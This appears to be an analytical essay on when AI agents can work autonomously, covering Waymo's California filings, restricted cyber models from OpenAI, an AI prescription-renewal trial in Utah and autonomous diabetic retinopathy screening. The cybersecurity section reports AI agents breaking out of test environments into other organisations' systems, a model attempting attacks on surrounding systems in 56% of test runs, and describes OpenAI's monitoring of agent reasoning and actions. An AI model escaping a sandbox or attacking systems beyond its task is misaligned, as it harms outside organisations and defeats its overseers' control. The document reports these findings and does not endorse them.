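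California requires Waymo to report its rides, collisions and requests for help. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) analyses the filings for July to September. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Over the quarter, its cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state. For each kind of event, the last column of the table shows the distance a car would have a 50% chance of driving without one, assuming the risk is the same in every mile.

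| Event | Number in the quarter | Average distance between events | Distance with a 50% chance of no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop with remote assistance | 161,824 | 206 miles | 143 miles |
| Collision, including minor contact | 201 | 166,000 miles | 115,000 miles |

At an average of 15 miles an hour, Waymo's cars drive for less than ten hours between needing help and nearly four working years between collisions. These intervals are like two time horizons for the same system. The cars need help about 800 times for every collision. They can operate without a human driver even though they often can't continue alone, because they usually respond to difficulty by stopping.

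A stop with remote assistance doesn't always mean the car was stuck. In its filings with the regulator, Waymo has raised the question of whether the car needed the assistance to proceed. Dividing all stops by all rides gives 4 stops per 100 rides, but nearly half of the miles had no rider on board. If stops were spread evenly over all miles, a passenger on an average ride of 4.25 miles would have about a 2% chance of one.

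High stakes raise the success rate a self-driving car needs, but that rate is still achievable. Counting all collisions, there was about one for every 20,000 rides in the quarter. If removing the human driver saves $10 a ride, for example, the saving exceeds the cost of collisions as long as the average collision costs less than about $200,000. This test is stricter than it should be, because human drivers have collisions too and only the difference should count against the self-driving car.

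California's collision rate isn't enough to compare Waymo with human drivers, because the state counts any contact, however minor, and people rarely report a scraped bumper. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used injury crashes instead, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers on comparable roads. The researchers work for Waymo, and serious crashes are rare enough that the exact percentage is uncertain. The study predates much of Waymo's recent expansion, so it doesn't measure how well the cars drive in the new areas.

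Waymo keeps the required reliability achievable partly by choosing where its cars drive. In 2026 it stopped using freeways for more than two months, then gradually restored access from the end of July. Hubbard reports that California collisions fell from 291 to 201 between the second and third quarters while mileage rose by 18%, so the rate fell from about 10 to 6 per million miles. Some of that drop could come from changes in where and when the cars drove rather than from better driving.

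Regulators also decide where the cars may operate. The California Department of Motor Vehicles approves the areas for driverless driving, and the Public Utilities Commission oversees passenger service. Waymo asked the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for more of northern and southern California (CPUC, 2026). Hubbard reports that the approved territory covers 18 counties, up from five in Waymo's previous filing. Waymo is allowed to offer rides throughout this territory, but it might not yet serve all of it.

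Driverless operation still involves people. Waymo says its remote staff respond to requests from the car or suggest a path while the car continues to drive itself. Since July 2026, California has required a voice link between emergency workers near a driverless car and a remote human operator, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. A background paper for the California Assembly (2026) describes new rules from April that give the Department of Motor Vehicles more enforcement powers and also allow heavy driverless vehicles on the roads.

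The driver-supervised Tesla system whose horizon METR found to be doubling about every 20 months could drive on many more roads than Waymo's taxis, but a person had to watch the road and be ready to take over. If such a car makes a mistake at 60 miles an hour, it travels 88 feet in each second that the driver takes to react. A Waymo car that has stopped for remote help can wait much longer, although it may block traffic. A remote worker can therefore help many cars in turn, while a supervised car needs a driver's full attention for the whole journey.

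Driving is the clearest evidence that high stakes don't rule out autonomy. Because of the stakes, Waymo's cars couldn't drive autonomously in a particular area until the company could satisfy regulators there, and they still can't elsewhere. A car that could drive anywhere but sometimes failed without warning would be more capable in one sense, but it would still need a driver.

### Cybersecurity

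In cybersecurity, the developer restricts what the model may do for most users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. A model can reach this level by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turning them into working attacks without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from only a general goal.

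OpenAI's experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file, and combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user full control. OpenAI also tested Astra on 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. OpenAI chose recently disclosed flaws because Astra might have seen older ones in training. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

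These tests don't record how long the work would take a person, so they can't place Astra on METR's scale or on the UK AI Security Institute's separate cyber scale. They are still strong evidence that an agent can do long and difficult cyber work alone. OpenAI ran them on its own model, though the result gave it a reason to delay a product.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced release plans that limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Other approved defenders would get access later through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for security professionals. Fast Company Middle East reports that the public version refuses advanced tasks such as finding exploits, or ways to use a flaw to attack a system. The restrictions followed a summer in which AI agents broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

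An earlier pair of models better shows how much such restrictions matter. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of it with extra security training. OpenAI measured how often each model carried out requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits.

| Model and access | Advanced requests carried out |
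|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, approved defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, specially approved users | 95.0% |

The difference in skill between GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol is much smaller. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on one test of turning known flaws into attacks, but Sol did better on a harder one under the standard limit on turns. Sol also scored higher at finding and reporting flaws. Removing the filters around Sol barely changed how often it complied, because OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse. Agents carry out so few advanced cyber requests for ordinary users that, judged by that rate alone, they would seem almost useless for this work.

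The usual calculation for delegation weighs a user's gain against the user's loss, so it leaves out the people a cyber agent could attack. Suppose a million people would each gain $100 from unrestricted access, but one user in 10,000 would use it to do $1 million of damage to others. The 100 attackers would cause $100 million of damage, cancelling the gain. If OpenAI vetted users so strictly that it admitted only a tenth of the honest ones and one of the 100 attackers, the gain would be about $10 million and the damage $1 million. Restricting access would then be worthwhile even though it excluded 90% of honest users.

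High stakes are therefore the main limit on cyber agents' autonomy, and that limit can tighten as models improve. Greater reliability lets a firm hand more work to an invoice agent because the agent makes fewer costly mistakes, but it also makes a cyber agent more useful to an attacker. OpenAI also has to consider the risk that the agent acts against its user's wishes, which better training could reduce. In tests based on the summer's incidents and run without the usual cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of attempts, and Astra never did.

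OpenAI has commercial reasons both to restrict access and to widen it. Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. It has since introduced a stronger specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, for a limited number of customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which summarises coverage by two technology news sites, reports that a search covering 948 potential flaws in the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million. That is about $1,270 per potential flaw, cheap enough that defenders without access may lose a lot.

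Some security researchers argue, according to The Vanguard USA, that attackers can use openly available models with the safeguards removed, while defenders with the lower level of access must work around refusals. This objection is stronger if the open models are almost as good as the restricted ones, because the restrictions then mostly slow down people who obey the rules. If the open models are a year behind, the restrictions give defenders a year to repair the flaws that a stronger model can find.

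OpenAI also restricts approved users. It requires identity checks and legal undertakings, and urges customers to have an automatic reviewer examine an agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out. It also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for all users. If the monitoring detects possible unauthorised behaviour, OpenAI may ask a user of ChatGPT or its coding agent to review the action, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI warns that this can interrupt legitimate work unrelated to security, including long-running tasks. Precautions against cyber risk can therefore reduce the autonomy of agents doing ordinary software work.

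### Prescriptions and eye examinations

In medicine, the law can require a person to do a task that looks easy to automate. One example is authorising drug refills, which Anthropic never observed Claude doing. In the United States, a licensed clinician normally has to authorise a prescription. An agent may collect the patient's history and prepare the renewal, but however well it does this, it can't give the final approval under current rules.

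Politico reported in January 2026 that Utah had agreed to a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, could renew some prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The trial covered about 190 common medicines and excluded painkillers and drugs for attention disorders. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system worked alone. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance for the system, so that a patient it harmed would have someone to claim against.

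The published evidence of capability was thin for such a step. Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. But urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription, and a plan that matches a doctor's can still be wrong. The review of 250 renewals is closer to the real task, but it can't rule out rare errors. Even if doctors found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2% at the 95% confidence level, or 1,200 mistakes in 100,000 renewals.

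Prescription renewals are still a sensible place to begin. A doctor has already chosen the medicine, the patient has taken it before, and the system can refer doubtful cases to a doctor. Refusing every uncertain renewal would be safer but less useful, since a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets may also be harmed. Evaluating the trial would therefore require counting delayed renewals as well as wrong ones.

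The evidence is better for a narrower medical task, checking eye photographs for damage caused by diabetes. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reports a test of a system called IDx-DR on 819 patients. The system detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it, exceeding the minimums of 85% and 82.5% set before the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018 to give a result without a clinician also interpreting the images.

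A system that misses 13% of serious cases can still work alone in ordinary doctors' offices, where the alternative is often a referral that the patient never follows up. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the system would find 87 of them and also refer about 84 healthy people to a specialist. The specialist can correct the unnecessary referrals, and a later examination may catch some of the missed cases before the patient loses sight. The required success rate is much lower than for a driverless taxi because the system makes one recommendation and a person still gives the treatment.

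A legal limit based on the stakes best explains why a person stays in charge of prescriptions, although the thin evidence of capability is a good reason to relax the law slowly. Removing the limit would take more than a better model, because authorities would also have to decide which test the model must pass and who is responsible when it fails. The eye examination had a fixed test and a regulator that could approve the result, while Utah had to make a special agreement.

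### When a short horizon is enough

A time horizon treats every failure alike, but agents in these four fields fail in different ways. Suppose an agent completes a share s of its tasks, passes a share a to a person in time, and fails harmfully on the remaining share q. If a success saves V, a handover costs H and a harmful failure costs L, its average value per task is:

sV − aH − qL

Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their tasks, where a success saves $10, a handover costs $2 and a harmful failure costs $100. The first hands over 39% and fails harmfully on 1%, so it gains $4.22 per task, while the second hands over 20% and fails harmfully on 20%, so it loses $14.40. If their tasks are equally long, METR's method would give both agents the same horizon, but a firm should let the first work alone and supervise the second closely.

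| Field | Who can step in | What mainly limits further autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | The customer, then the firm's staff | Integration, especially access to accounts and refunds |
| Driverless taxis | Remote staff, the company and regulators | Stakes, with a standard that companies must meet in each area |
| Cybersecurity | The developer, automatic monitors and some users | Stakes, mainly harm to people outside the transaction |
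| Prescriptions | A doctor, except where a regulator allows otherwise | Stakes, in the form of a law |

An agent with a short time horizon can still work autonomously if the work comes in short pieces and the agent can hand over a difficult piece before doing harm. Handover also has to be easy. Waymo's cars can stop, and a customer service agent can transfer a chat, but an agent halfway through a large change to a firm's accounts may leave a mess that takes longer to understand than the whole job would have taken. The agent must also recognise when it needs help. In OSWorld 2.0, agents often guessed when they should have asked the user, so giving them a way to call a person would not have been enough.

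Repetition also makes it possible to show that an agent is reliable. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one case in 1,000 goes wrong takes about 3,000 consecutive cases without an error. A service desk that handles 500 cases a day could collect them in six days. A law firm that settles 30 lawsuits a year would need 100 years, and it would replace the agent many times in that period. Even if an agent could do months of legal work, the firm might be unable to find out whether the agent was safe to leave unsupervised.

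A long time horizon doesn't lead to autonomy when errors are serious and the work is too rare or too varied for anyone to measure the error rate, when the harm falls on outsiders who never agreed to the risk, or when the law requires a named person to approve the result. Greater capability can help with measuring the error rate if it makes the work easier to check. Harm to outsiders and legal approval requirements have to be addressed by deciding who may use the agent and who is liable for its mistakes.

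The invoice job fits the conditions for autonomy better than you would expect from its length. A batch that takes a clerk 56 minutes is many small tasks, and the agent could enter the invoices that match a purchase order and leave the rest for the clerk. As long as one wrong entry didn't affect the others, the agent would need a time horizon of minutes rather than an hour. After counting errors over several thousand invoices, the firm could let the agent approve small payments alone while a person continued to approve large ones.
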